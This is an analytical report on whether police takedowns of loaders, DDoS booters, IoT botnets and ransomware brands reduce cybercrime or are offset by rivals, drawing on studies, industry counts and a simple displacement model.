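SocGholish had survived every earlier round and led the loader rankings for years. In June 2026 police cleaned 14,971 hacked websites that had been showing its fake browser updates. The same operation found leaked logins for 1.4 million websites. The cleaned sites equal about 1% of that number, and unless the owners of the others change their passwords, SocGholish's operators or anyone else with the list can hack them again. Infoblox, a security company that took part, expects an attempt to rebuild or change methods. It said in a statement carried by Zawya that nearly 55% of its cloud customers had encountered SocGholish activity in 2026 before the operation, but there is no comparable figure for the months since.

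Bitsight predicted in June that both Amadey and StealC would have new servers within weeks, and it was right about StealC. Nobody appears to have published a count for Amadey since then. Amadey was not among the November targets, which could mean that it is gone, small, or still under police investigation.

The November round removed 218 Gootloader domains and cleaned 681 websites. The US Justice Department counts at least 25,000 infected computers since 2018, according to Otto, while German police put the worldwide number in the millions. Network Security Magazine's *Operation Endgame Takes Down Gootloader, CastleRAT and StealC Servers* reports that Dutch police are still investigating the main suspect. CastleRAT, a program for controlling a victim's computer remotely, comes from the same makers as CastleLoader, so police had reached a group that rose after the 2024 round, though their announcement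 doesn't mention CastleLoader.

### Did delivery move away from email?

Emotet and Qakbot relied on email. Many later campaigns instead use ClickFix, in which a fake error message or verification page persuades visitors to run a command that infects their own machine. If customers switched to such methods because police had removed the email loaders, this would be displacement from one method to another, and counts of loaders alone would not show it.

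The timing suggests that takedowns weren't the main cause, because these methods were in use before the first Endgame round. SocGholish has used fake browser updates since 2017. The suppliers that Black Basta and Cactus turned to after Qakbot's fall were using malicious adverts in late 2023. MintsLoader campaigns, which often relied on victims running a script themselves, began in early 2024. Recorded Future describes a broader shift towards tricking users into infecting themselves, which it explains as a way to rely less on exploiting software flaws. Its report doesn't measure the shift or attribute it to police action.

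Attackers also still use email. The police describe phishing campaigns as Amadey's main route to victims. A group that Recorded Future calls TAG-160 uses ClickFix to install CastleLoader at freight companies, and its attacks typically start with an email containing a fake shipping quote. In such campaigns, ClickFix has replaced the malicious attachment.

Takedowns probably pushed some groups in this direction, judging by the later methods of Black Basta's attackers and Qakbot's alleged leader. But those are individual cases, and an analyst would need monthly figures on how infections began, starting well before May 2024, to tell whether the shift sped up across the market after police acted.

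## What does the market for DDoS attacks show, where the volume can be counted?

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or a home connection with traffic until it stops working. Booters are websites that sell such attacks to anyone, typically for $10 to $20 a month. Many customers are teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game or disrupt an exam at school. Researchers have weekly counts of these attacks going back to 2014, so they can estimate a takedown's effect on the number of attacks, and how long it lasted, much better than they can for loaders.

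These counts are of reflection attacks, in which a booter sends small requests to badly configured servers and forges the return address, so that the servers send much larger replies to the victim. Researchers run honeypots, machines that pose as such servers but don't pass on the flood. When a booter tries to use a honeypot, the researchers can see whom it is attacking and when. The method covers only attacks over UDP, a protocol that makes return addresses easy to forge.

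*Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, compared the honeypot records with leaked logs from Webstresser, the largest booter of its day. The honeypots had caught 97% of Webstresser's attacks that used three common types of server, but only a third of its reflection attacks overall.

About three-quarters of booters also advertise a running total of their attacks, which researchers record every week. Booters have a reason to exaggerate, so Collier and colleagues looked for signs of invented numbers and excluded one booter that often reported multiples of 1,000. The ten most active booters' figures varied as real counts do, and the totals fell sharply at the same times as the honeypot counts.

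### Estimating the weeks without a takedown

An interrupted time series is a statistical model of a regular count, such as attacks per week, with an extra term for the weeks after an event. Collier and colleagues used a version for counts that vary a lot, called negative binomial regression. Leaving out a small adjustment for Easter, it has the form

$$\ln \mu_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + s_{m(t)} + \sum_k \delta_k I_k(t)$$

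Here $\mu_t$ is the expected number of attacks in week $t$, $\beta_1$ is the growth trend, and $s_{m(t)}$ is the usual effect of that month. As in Edwards and colleagues' spam model, $I_k(t)$ is a switch, here on in every week that disruption $k$ affected. With every switch at 0, the model gives the expected number of attacks without any disruption. The effect of a disruption is $e^{\delta_k} - 1$, so a coefficient $\delta_k$ of −0.393 means 32% fewer attacks than expected.

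In this model, attacks trended upward by about 1% a week, so a market that stayed level for ten weeks would end up about 10% below its expected size.

The model's main weakness is how Collier and colleagues chose which weeks to treat as disrupted. They looked for periods when attacks fell well below the model's predictions, found five, and then matched them to police actions and other events. With about a dozen candidate events in under three years, some of the matches could be coincidences. Choosing the weeks after seeing the drops also makes each drop look more significant than it is.

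### The seizure of 15 sites in 2018

On 19 December 2018 the FBI announced three arrests and the seizure of 15 booter domains, which took seven working booters offline. Collier and colleagues estimate that attacks were 32% below the expected level for ten weeks. The drop was 49% in the United States, but attacks in France hardly changed, perhaps because French-speaking customers had their own booters.

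In *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), Kopp, Santanna and colleagues studied the same seizure using traffic records from two internet providers and a large exchange point, where networks pass traffic to one another. Requests to the servers that booters use for reflection fell steeply, in one case to about 5% of the earlier level. But neither the traffic reaching victims nor the number of systems under attack fell significantly.

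Collier and colleagues attribute the difference to seasonal patterns, which Kopp and colleagues ignored when they compared the 30 or 40 days before the seizure with the same period afterwards. Collier and colleagues' own results suggest another reason. Their model puts attacks 40% below the expected level for the eight weeks from late October up to the seizure, a period that began around the time a court sentenced one of the creators of Mirai, a botnet of infected cameras and routers. Compared with those weeks, a level 32% below normal after the seizure would look like no change. The seizure may therefore have prolonged an existing slump, though it probably had some effect of its own, since the booters' totals dropped sharply straight afterwards.

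Before the seizure, three large booters and many small ones shared the market. The FBI closed two of the large ones, and the third ended up with about 60% of the attacks. If total attacks were still a third below normal at that point, the survivor was carrying out about 40% of the normal volume. It had probably carried out less than that when it had two large competitors, so it seems to have picked up some of their customers.

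Smaller booters gained less. Collier and colleagues note that a sudden influx of customers can overwhelm a small booter until its attacks stop working. Some newcomers lasted only a few weeks. By the booters' own totals, growth resumed only in March, when one of the seized booters returned under a similar name. Another seized booter had returned much faster. Kopp and colleagues had bought attacks from it before the FBI seized it, and three days after the seizure they found it at a new address, registered six months in advance, where their old account still worked.

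From March 2019 the honeypot counts stayed roughly flat while the booters' own totals kept growing. Collier and colleagues think booters were switching from reflection to botnets, which send traffic directly to the victim, so honeypots don't record it. Honeypot counts alone would therefore have made the 2018 seizure look more successful than it was.

### The seizures of 2022 and 2023

Police tried again on a larger scale on 14 December 2022, when they seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating at the time. Police in the US and Britain also arrested seven people. A second wave on 5 May 2023 hit 11 booters, nine of them for the second time. For *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) had unusually good data because they worked with the police on these operations. They tested and ranked the booters beforehand and hosted the page to which police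 redirected visitors to the seized sites.

After the first wave, 25 of the 48 booters came back, in a median of 19 hours. Most of them kept their name and changed only the ending of the web address. After the second wave, all 11 came back, in a median of 42 hours. But once an operator had registered a new address, the site was typically running within two hours, compared with eight in the first wave. Operators had also started to move away from American registrars, which US police can reach most easily, and the US share of seized domains fell from 88% to 69%.

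Few visitors to the seized sites moved to their replacements. Similarweb, a web analytics company, estimated that the seized sites had 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day before the first wave. Their replacements settled at about 5,000. Vu and colleagues describe this as a fall of 80% to 90%, although their rounded figures give a slightly smaller drop. When police seized some of the replacements in May, total traffic to the replacements fell by 70% but recovered within two weeks. By then, the remaining users were probably the most committed customers.

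Vu and colleagues used four sets of attack data. Two came from Hopscotch and AmpPot, which are separate honeypot networks. The third was alerts from the customer networks of Netscout, a company that sells DDoS protection, and these cover direct attacks as well as reflection. The fourth was attack totals from 207 booters' websites. The percentages below are converted from Vu and colleagues' published coefficients with the same formula as before.

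| Source | Weekly attacks before and after the first wave | First wave, Dec 2022 | Christmas 2021, no seizures | Second wave, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch | 45,000 to 25,000 | −39% | −37% | +27% (n.s.) |
| AmpPot | 80,000 to 40,000 | −43% | +24% (n.s.) | −33% (n.s.) |
| Netscout, UDP attacks | 100,000 to 70,000 | −16% | −18% | +3% (n.s.) |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | −13% | −9% (n.s.) | 0% (n.s.) |

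*n.s. = not statistically significant*

Attacks fell significantly in all four sources after the first wave, then recovered within about six weeks. Hopscotch's count later rose above its previous level. Direct attacks over TCP, another protocol, did not fall significantly in Netscout's data, which is consistent with an effect on booters rather than on DDoS attacks in general. The booters' own totals are more than a hundred times as large as Netscout's count, so they are a poor measure of the number of attacks, but their percentage change is still useful if the booters exaggerate consistently.

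None of the sources shows a significant fall after the second wave. The AmpPot estimate is too imprecise to be much use, since it is compatible with anything from a 58% fall to a 9% rise. Netscout's figures and the booters' own totals are much steadier, and they make a fall of more than about 10% unlikely. Any effect on the overall market was therefore small, as expected given that police took down fewer booters and all of them returned within days.

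### Who supplied the attacks after the first wave?

After the 2018 seizure, the largest surviving booter expanded. In the winter of 2022–23, the two largest booters, which together reported more than half of all attacks, survived both waves but grew only in line with their earlier trend. Vu and colleagues attribute the recovery to small new booters, none of which gained a large share of the market. One large booter did take over some customers after the second wave, but it grew much less than the 2018 survivor had.

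If visits are roughly proportional to attacks, these figures imply a displacement ratio close to 1 by February 2023. Total attack volume was back to normal while the returned sites had perhaps a fifth of their old traffic, so other suppliers must have made up nearly all of the difference. But visits may be a poor guide to attacks, because people who attack a friend once and lose interest account for many visits and few attacks, and heavy customers may have followed their booter to its new address.

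Some heavy customers never visit the website. Larger booters sell capacity to smaller ones, whose sites pass on orders automatically. Vu and colleagues saw these orders still arriving at the seized addresses. The orders fell from about 1,400 sessions a day to fewer than 300 within a week, so most resellers noticed the seizures quickly. One customer, probably a reseller, was still repeatedly ordering three-hour attacks on the same few victims months later.

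It is also unclear how many of the new booters were really new. Vu and colleagues identified returning booters mainly from announcements in their Telegram channels. An operator who started again under a different name without telling his old customers would have counted as a newcomer, so some of the apparent displacement may have been rebuilding. But real newcomers could enter the market easily, because the source code of many booters had leaked, and at least one operator who quit after the first wave put his code up for sale.

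Customers had no difficulty finding alternatives either. About a quarter of the IP addresses that visited the seized sites visited more than one, which shows that many customers already knew several suppliers. The visits don't show where those customers bought their next attack.

### Fake booters and warnings

Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) used the seizures to make customers distrust the booters that remained. Before the first wave of seizures, it set up fake booters. It later showed people who registered a warning that buying attacks is illegal, and police visited a few of them at home. The fake sites had 7,001 visits over about two months, peaking at 1,234 on 30 December 2022. Each drew about four times as many visits as the average seized or returned booter, but interest faded after about a week.

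The NCA revealed its fake sites in March 2023. On Hack Forums, a large forum for novice hackers, users warned one another about them, and Vu and colleagues found more fear of arrest there than five years earlier. Messages in the seized booters' Telegram channels fell from about 1,000 to 300 a week over two months. Some operators also lost confidence. One wrote the day after the first wave of seizures that his illegal income was risky and unsustainable. But attacks had returned to their old level by February, so any loss of confidence didn't reduce the total for long. The separate effect of the fake sites can't be measured, because they went into use at the same time as the seizures.

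An earlier NCA campaign is easier to judge because attacks on British targets can be compared with attacks on American ones. From December 2017 to June 2018 the agency bought Google adverts that warned people in Britain who searched for booters. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American ones continued to rise. Customers in both countries used much the same booters, so a supply problem should have affected both. The campaign did not target suppliers and seems to have discouraged new customers, but growth resumed within a few months of its end. Vu and colleagues found that similar adverts in other European countries had mixed results.

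### Takedown or Christmas?

The 2018 seizure and the first wave of 2022 both took place in mid-December. Police choose this time because more people are at home playing games and attacks tend to increase. But other researchers have often found that attacks fall around Christmas, which would make a seizure look effective.

Vu and colleagues tested this by analysing Christmas 2021, when there were no seizures, as if a takedown had happened then. In the Hopscotch and Netscout data, the fall in 2021 was about as large as the one after the seizures a year later. The evidence for an effect therefore comes mostly from the other two sources, which show a clear fall only in 2022. Vu and colleagues add that Netscout's count of UDP attacks reached its lowest point that winter. They regard the measured fall as an upper limit on the seizures' effect.

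Their data cover only two Christmases, and the model has a separate variable for each, so it gives little indication of what a normal Christmas looks like. The 2018 estimate has the same problem. Collier and colleagues' model covers three Christmases, all within periods that it treats as disruptions. One of these is a three-week drop that began on 19 December 2017, which they connect with the sentencing of a man involved in a booter called vDOS, but which could just as easily be a holiday lull.

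The second wave took place in May, so it avoids this problem, and it had no measurable effect. But it was much smaller, so it can't show that the December seizures achieved nothing. A large seizure at another time of year would be a much better test.

### Operation PowerOFF since 2024

Police from many countries have continued to seize booters in Operation PowerOFF. In December 2024 they took down 27 and identified 300 customers for further action. In May 2025 Polish police arrested four people and US agencies seized nine domains, according to ASIS International. The largest round by number of countries was in April 2026, when 21 took part. Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF* cites Europol's figures of 53 domains, four arrests, 25 search warrants and more than 75,000 warnings to customers. Police also had databases with over three million user accounts, though one person can open many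 accounts and some users never buy an attack.

Finding another 53 domains more than three years after the first wave suggests that the supply had renewed itself, but it doesn't show how many attacks those sites were selling. Nobody appears to have published a model of attack counts for the rounds since 2023, so there is no good estimate of their effect. Police have focused more on customers, which makes sense if newcomers can replace suppliers within weeks. The NCA also asked Google at least 25 times in 2024 to remove booters from its search results, and Vu and colleagues report that booters have almost disappeared from search engines. This makes it harder for new booters to find customers, so it could slow replacement even if it doesn't affect existing ones.

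### Competition for infected devices

Reflection attacks use other people's servers without infecting them, but the largest attacks now come from botnets of household devices. The operators of these botnets compete for the same machines and customers. Mirai's author made this competition easy to join by publishing the source code in 2016, which let anyone build a version of it.

Aisuru was the biggest of these botnets in mid-2025. It infected routers and cameras until about August, when its operators moved on to Android TV boxes with a separate program called Kimwolf, according to Unit 42. Many cheap TV boxes come with software that lets strangers route traffic through the owner's home connection. Kimwolf's operators rented these connections to reach a maintenance feature on the boxes that requires no password. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) put the number of infected systems at about two million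 in January.

In *The $30 attack box* (Meyer, 2026), an analyst at the network equipment company Nokia says Aisuru absorbed devices from RapperBot after police took down that earlier botnet. This is one of the few reports of a rival taking over a removed botnet's machines. Those devices explain little of Aisuru's growth, however. Meyer puts RapperBot at 30,000 to 50,000 devices and Aisuru at 300,000 to 500,000, so RapperBot's devices could make up at most a sixth of Aisuru.

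Kimwolf overtook Aisuru in November 2025, but the same people ran both, so this was not one rival replacing another. Meyer links a third botnet, JackSkid, to the same operation through a shared encryption method and signing certificates.

Two takedowns of Kimwolf's domains disrupted the botnet in December 2025, but by early February its operators were using a new version with several layers of backup for finding its control servers. On 19 March 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it had seized control servers and domains of Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, while police in Canada and Germany acted against suspected operators. If Meyer is right about JackSkid, most of this action was against one operation with several brands, so it was much narrower than the count of four botnets suggests.

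Together, the botnets had infected more than three million devices and launched over 300,000 attacks, according to CyberScoop's *Justice Department disrupts botnet networks that hijacked 3 million devices*. FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* (2026) summarises court documents that attribute more than 200,000 attack commands to Aisuru, over 90,000 to JackSkid and about 25,000 to Kimwolf. Kimwolf had far more devices than Aisuru but accounted for less than a tenth of the commands, perhaps partly because it started about a year later. Device counts are therefore a poor measure of how much attack business a takedown removes.

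On 18 March, the day before the police action, Nokia reported that a new Mirai-based botnet was infecting tens of thousands of Android TV boxes and removing rival malware from them. FastNetMon, which sells DDoS protection, presents this botnet as evidence that others fill the gap after a takedown, but it can't have been a response to a police action that hadn't happened yet. Meyer lists two more botnets that appeared on 20 and 28 March, and attributes all of them to a "land rush" after Kimwolf showed that its method worked. KrebsOnSecurity similarly dates the first imitators to the weeks after 2 January, when the security company Synthient published details of the weakness Kimwolf was exploiting.

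New botnets have continued to appear since the police action. In May 2026 the security company Hunt.io described xlabs_v1, another Mirai-based botnet, which is rented out for attacks on game servers, according to ThaiCERT's *New xlabs_v1 Botnet Targets IoT Devices via Exposed ADB Services* (2026). Aviatrix, a vendor whose summary is a weaker source, writes that xlabs_v1 also removes competing malware. *The invisible warzone*, by Davila, Navarrete and Santos, describes several botnets competing for the same TV boxes through the same open feature. The source code of one of them, TuxBot, shows clear signs that a language model helped write it.

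Removing a rival's malware makes sense only if devices are scarce or if two botnets on one device interfere with each other. Meyer estimates that 100 to 200 million devices could be open to this kind of infection, against about three million active in Kimwolf at its peak. If so, rivals had plenty of room to grow while Kimwolf was running, and its disruption gave them little that they couldn't already get. But attackers may be able to reach far fewer devices easily, in which case a takedown that leaves devices unprotected does free them for the next operator. Tracking individual devices could settle this by showing whether those that Kimwolf lost in March were more likely than similar devices to join another botnet afterwards.

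KrebsOnSecurity reported that a suspected Kimwolf operator was arrested in Ottawa in May 2026. The arrest may keep that botnet from returning, but it does nothing about the boxes. Nokia's count of devices taking part in DDoS attacks on a given day rose from one million to eight million over the year to spring 2026. Meyer doesn't say how much of that rise came after the March action.

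## Did ransomware fall when its suppliers and brands were taken down?

Ransomware gangs bought access to companies' networks from the operators of Emotet, Trickbot and Qakbot, and the police behind Operation Endgame want to cut that supply. Police have also targeted the gangs directly. In most large gangs, a brand's operators write the ransomware and run a website that names victims, while affiliates break into companies and usually keep 70% to 80% of each ransom. If a brand disappears, its affiliates keep their skills and sometimes their access to victims' networks, so they can join another brand, much as a loader's customers can switch loaders.

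### What the three measures count

The most quoted figures come from leak sites, where gangs name victims and threaten to publish their data. The names are public, but the gangs choose what to post. Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026) reports that the research company Comparitech counted 2,627 claimed attacks from July to September 2026, of which victims had confirmed 247. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (Chainalysis, 2025) notes that more than 100 organisations appeared on two or more leak sites in 2024.

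Leak-site counts can also rise because fewer victims pay. If gangs attacked 1,000 companies and named only those that refused to pay, the sites would list 640 names when 36% paid and 810 when 19% paid, a 27% increase with no extra attacks. Real gangs are less consistent, and some name victims before negotiations have finished.

Incident responders and police count real cases, but only those that victims report to them. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) warns that the cases handled by its subsidiary Coveware, which negotiates with gangs for victims, are not a representative sample. In Coveware's cases for the second quarter of 2026, lone operators ranked first among attackers, with 17%. Qilin, the gang that has topped many leak-site rankings this year, wasn't in the top five. Police counts also depend on victims' willingness to report, so a new legal duty to report could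 raise them even in a year when attacks fell.

Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, instead measures gangs' income by adding up what victims paid into addresses it has identified as theirs. Its estimate for any year grows later as it finds more addresses. Payments are also a poor measure of damage. The 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover stopped car production in several countries and cost an estimated £1.9 billion, according to Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026).

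### ALPHV and LockBit

ALPHV, also known as BlackCat, was one of the highest-earning gangs of 2023. In December of that year the FBI seized several of its websites and gave hundreds of victims a way to unlock their files, but ALPHV moved to new sites and continued. Its own operators ended it. In early March 2024 they reportedly kept a $22 million ransom from Change Healthcare, a US company that processes medical claims, without paying the affiliate behind the attack, and then shut down. Running off with money owed to business partners is known as an exit scam. (Chainalysis dates the exit to January, before the Change Healthcare attack.)

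LockBit was the most widely used ransomware of 2023. In February 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency, the FBI and police from other countries seized its servers, cryptocurrency accounts and decryption keys in Operation Cronos. They later arrested several alleged members, and US prosecutors indicted the alleged leader, Dmitry Khoroshev, according to CFO Dive. Police also found that LockBit had kept stolen data that victims had paid it to delete.

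LockBit had a new site within days of the takedown, according to TechRepublic's *Ransomware Payments Decreased by 35% in 2024*. It kept naming victims, but Allan Liska of Recorded Future told Chainalysis that as many as 68% of the names were repeats or made up. Payments to LockBit fell by about 79% from the first half of 2024 to the second, so the new site did not restore most of its income. LockBit was in the top ten by number of victims again in early 2026, then dropped out in the third quarter, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026).

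### Where the affiliates went

A new brand, RansomHub, appeared in February 2024 and named more victims that year than any other gang. Chainalysis writes that RansomHub took in many of the operators displaced from LockBit and ALPHV, but doesn't trace any of them. The Change Healthcare case is better evidence of such a move. In April 2024 RansomHub demanded a second ransom for the data stolen from the company, so the unpaid ALPHV affiliate had probably taken the data to RansomHub or passed it to someone who did.

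RansomHub went offline at the start of April 2025. Nord Security, another company that counts attacks, lists it among the gangs that police acted against, but no police force announced a takedown at the time. Qilin's list of victims grew quickly over the following months, and many analysts concluded that RansomHub's affiliates had moved there. This is plausible because the affiliates needed a new brand and Qilin was recruiting, but Qilin was already growing, and we can't tell from its listings who carried out the attacks.

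The founder of The Gentlemen, a gang that now rivals Qilin, appears to have run one of Qilin's top affiliate crews until a dispute over an unpaid share. He then offered his former colleagues 90% of each ransom, according to Nord Security's Mantas Sabeckis in Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026). His account is based on posts in criminal forums. If it is right, affiliates change brands over pay as well as after police action, so some of the movement after a takedown would have happened anyway.

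Payment records could establish which criminals moved between ransomware brands. Chainalysis linked four brands to one Iranian criminal through shared deposit addresses, and it connects Akira with a newer brand, Fog, because both launder money the same way. Similar tracing of payments to LockBit's former affiliates would show how many joined RansomHub.

By the third quarter of 2026 leak sites were naming more victims than ever, although three companies disagree about how many more.

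| Counted by | Victims, July–September 2026 | Change on previous quarter | Change on a year earlier | Qilin | The Gentlemen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check Point | 2,830 | – | – | first | second |
| Nord Security | 2,894 | +8.6% | +50% | 363 | 383 |
| Comparitech | 2,627 | +27% | +61% | 357 | 342 |

Check Point counted 117 active brands, up from 91 in the previous quarter, and 42 of them had never named a victim before. The ten largest accounted for 49% of victims, down from 71% in the first quarter. Some of the newcomers may be old gangs under new names, and others barely lasted. Orova, for example, named 35 victims in August and two in September. DeadLock published most of its victims in a single batch in July, apparently from older cases. Even after discounting such entries, the number of claimed attacks has clearly more than recovered from the loss of LockBit and ALPHV.

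### Payments did not recover in the same way

Each year Chainalysis publishes a first estimate for the year just ended and revises the previous year's total.

| Published | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | $983m | $567m | $1.1bn | | |
| Early 2025 | | | $1.25bn | $814m | |
| Early 2026 | | | | $892m | $820m |

Ransomware payments fell by more than a quarter in 2024 and stayed about level in 2025, while the number of claimed victims rose by 50% in 2025. Comparing Chainalysis's first estimates for each year gives a fall of 26% in 2024 and a rise of 1% in 2025. Comparing its revised figures gives a fall of 29% in 2024, and Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to reach around $900 million or more. The usual headline figures, a 35% fall in 2024 and an 8% fall in 2025, exaggerate the decline because each compares a new estimate with one that Chainalysis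 has had an extra year to complete. The first row comes from ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*.

These totals allow a rough displacement ratio for income, assuming that every gang would have earned as much in 2024 as in 2023 without the two closures. If LockBit and ALPHV had taken 40% of the 2023 total and nothing in 2024, other gangs' income would have risen from $750 million to $892 million, replacing $142 million of the $500 million lost, a ratio of 0.28. LockBit did earn something in 2024, which would lower the ratio. If the two gangs' share was less than 29%, the rest of the market must have shrunk too. The assumption of level income is weak because 2023 was a record year and payments might have fallen anyway. Payments had also fallen by 42% in 2022, then nearly doubled.

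The fall in ransomware payments during 2024 is weaker evidence of a delayed effect from the action against LockBit than commentators often suggest. Victims paid $460 million in the first half of the year and about $354 million in the second, but the first half included a record $75 million payment to a gang called Dark Angels. Without that payment, the drop is 8%.

Payments may be rising again in 2026. The average income per case, calculated as the share of Coveware's clients who pay multiplied by the average payment, rose from about $87,000 in the third quarter of 2025 to $157,000 in the first quarter of 2026 and $357,000 in the second. A few very large payments account for much of the last figure, especially those from law firms to Silent Ransom, a group that steals data without encrypting it. The average payment fell by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to just over $1 million, but was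 still well above its level a year earlier. In ASCII.jp's interview *「身代金を払えば復元できる」は過去の幻想* ("Recovery through payment is an illusion of the past", 2026), James Finlay of Coveware also says that the money reaching criminals may not be falling and could even be growing.

### Why attacks can return without the income

A gang's income is the number of attacks times the share of victims who pay times the average payment. Takedowns can leave the number of attacks almost unchanged, since affiliates can quickly join a new brand and a leak site costs little to set up. The share who pay and the average payment depend partly on the brand's reputation. A victim who pays for a decryption key can test it, but one who pays for the deletion of stolen data has to trust the gang. LockBit's seized servers showed that its promises to delete data were worthless, and new brands have no track record.

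Lizzie Cookson of Coveware told Chainalysis that no group quickly absorbed LockBit's and ALPHV's market share, as others had done after earlier closures. Lone operators and newcomers took some of that share, but they tended to attack smaller companies and ask for less. The lack of a quick replacement is the best support for crediting the takedowns with the decline. Jackie Burns Koven of Chainalysis argued in The Record's *Ransomware payments drop for first time in years following law enforcement disruptions* (2025) that the end of LockBit and ALPHV had made affiliates and victims distrustful. Laura Galante, a former US intelligence official, said the aim was to break up the dominant brands, because smaller and more chaotic groups take longer to become effective again.

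But victims had been refusing to pay for years before these closures. According to Veeam, the share of Coveware's clients who paid fell from 77% to 20% over six years, and it was already 28% in the quarter of the LockBit action. So most of the decline came before that action, and it continued more slowly afterwards. The share rose to 36% in the quarter after police revealed that LockBit kept its victims' data, then fell to 25% by the end of 2024 and 19% in the second quarter of 2026. Finlay credits backups and security spending for the decline. DCOD's *Ransomware : moins de 10 % des victimes paient la rançon* (2026) adds legal pressure, such as North Carolina's ban on payments by public bodies.

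Other measures of refusal give different results. In a survey by Sophos (2026), 48% of victims whose data had been encrypted paid, close to the average of the past four years. The difference from Coveware's figures may be that victims of pure data theft account for much of the growing refusal. Only 15% of Coveware's clients in that position paid in the second quarter. TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge* reports Chainalysis's estimate that 28% of victims paid in 2025, down from 62.8% in 2024. But a year earlier Chainalysis had said that fewer than half of 2024's incidents ended in payment, so the size of that fall is doubtful.

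The two big closures, one by police and one by the gang itself, came within three weeks of each other, so the payment data can't separate their effects. The FBI's action may have partly caused ALPHV's exit, if its operators concluded that the brand was finished. A reasonable reading is that better preparation had been reducing the payment rate for years, and the closures then removed two brands that were unusually good at extracting large ransoms. This would explain both the long decline in Coveware's figures and the sharp fall in Chainalysis's total in 2024.

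eCrime.ch, which tracks leak sites, recorded more claimed victims in 2025 than in any previous year, so Nord Security goes too far in suggesting that the takedowns reduced attacks that year. Corsin Camichel, the founder of eCrime.ch, thinks that closing one gang no longer guarantees a meaningful effect on the whole market, and that police would do better to target access brokers and the tools that many gangs share.

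### Did any loader takedown reduce ransomware?

Annual ransom payment totals can't show the effect of one loader takedown. Victims paid large sums in 2021 and 2023, the years of the Emotet and Qakbot takedowns, but each total covers the months before and after the takedown and includes attacks that used other routes into companies. The closest to direct evidence is the 2024 decline in Black Basta's listed victims, which Mandiant tentatively attributed to a shortage of access after the Qakbot takedown.

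Access brokers provide a more general test, because infostealers and loaders open some of the networks that brokers sell. Chainalysis examined the 30 days after each of the brokers' highest-earning days in 2025. Ransomware payments rose above their usual level almost at once, and the number of American victims on leak sites rose after a lull of about ten days. This fits gangs buying access and then using it, though a busy month for criminals in general would raise payments and victim numbers too. The short delay also means that a real shortage of access should affect ransomware within weeks.

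Prices show little sign of such a shortage. The average price of access fell from about $1,427 in the first quarter of 2023 to $439 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Darkweb IQ, a company that monitors the trade. Over the same period police took down Qakbot and carried out the first three rounds of Endgame. Darkweb IQ attributes the fall to automation and the large number of passwords stolen by infostealers. Private offers rose from 725 in May 2025, when police hit Danabot and Lumma, to 1,127 in June, then fell to 460 by November and recovered to 675 in January 2026, so the supply is erratic. Access to the most valuable accounts, such as those that control a whole company's network, is still expensive, and takedowns may have made it scarcer without affecting the average.

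Chainalysis nonetheless thinks Endgame and similar operations raise gangs' costs, but concedes they have not drastically reduced the number of attacks. Gangs can also break into networks without loaders. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that phishing and other deception were the most common way in during the second quarter of 2026. The attackers often phoned employees and posed as IT support, a trick much like the one prosecutors attribute to Qakbot's alleged leader.

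## What decides how quickly and how fully a gap is filled?

Booter attacks returned to normal about six weeks after the seizures of December 2022. Spam took about four months to recover from the McColo shutdown, and Emotet was gone for almost ten months. Ransom payments in 2025 were well below their 2023 level, although gangs were naming more victims than ever. These outcomes differ partly because researchers counted different things. The rest of the difference depends on how easily customers could get the same service from someone else, and how willing they were to try.

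### What happens when a supplier disappears

Customers still want the service after a takedown, but it has become scarcer, so they pay more, wait longer or accept something worse. Rivals then have a reason to expand and outsiders have a reason to enter. A rival will expand if

$$\Delta R > \Delta C + qL$$

where $\Delta R$ is the extra income, $\Delta C$ the extra cost, $q$ the added risk of arrest and $L$ what an arrest would cost the rival. A takedown raises $\Delta R$. If rivals think they are next, it also raises $q$, so the same police action can attract some suppliers and scare off others.

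How much of the lost volume returns depends on how strongly rivals and customers react to the price. Suppose police remove a small share $s$ of the market. For every 1% that the price rises, rivals supply $\varepsilon$% more and customers buy $\eta$% less. The price has to rise until these two reactions together cover the missing supply, which takes a rise of about $s/((1-s)\varepsilon+\eta)$. The rivals' gain is $(1-s)\varepsilon$ times that, so the displacement ratio is roughly

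$$D \approx \frac{(1-s)\varepsilon}{(1-s)\varepsilon+\eta}$$

If police remove a tenth of the market when $\eta$ is 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ is 2, the price rises by about 4% and rivals replace 78% of the loss. If rivals find it hard to grow and $\varepsilon$ is only 0.2, the price rises by about 15% and they replace 26%. The developer of an infostealer can serve new customers by handing out more copies, so $\varepsilon$ is very high and the price should hardly move. A steady price after a takedown can therefore mean that rivals easily replaced the supply, or that demand fell, in which case sales will have fallen too.

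### Spare capacity, second suppliers and new entrants

Darknet drug markets provide unusually detailed evidence on these conditions. They are shopping sites that people reach through Tor, software that hides users' locations. Independent sellers advertise drugs there, and buyers pay mostly in Bitcoin. Researchers can estimate sales because most buyers leave feedback on each purchase.

In December 2014 Dutch police arrested HollandOnline, one of the two largest Dutch sellers of MDMA on a market called Agora, and kept the arrest secret until March. Customers knew only that he had stopped selling, so the case shows how much spare capacity his rivals had when fear of arrest had little effect. Ladegaard's *Crime displacement in digital drug markets* reports that HollandOnline had been taking in about $11,800 a week. The combined income of 18 established Dutch rivals rose from about $33,200 to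 $40,200 a week, which gives a displacement ratio (their gain divided by his lost income) of 0.59.

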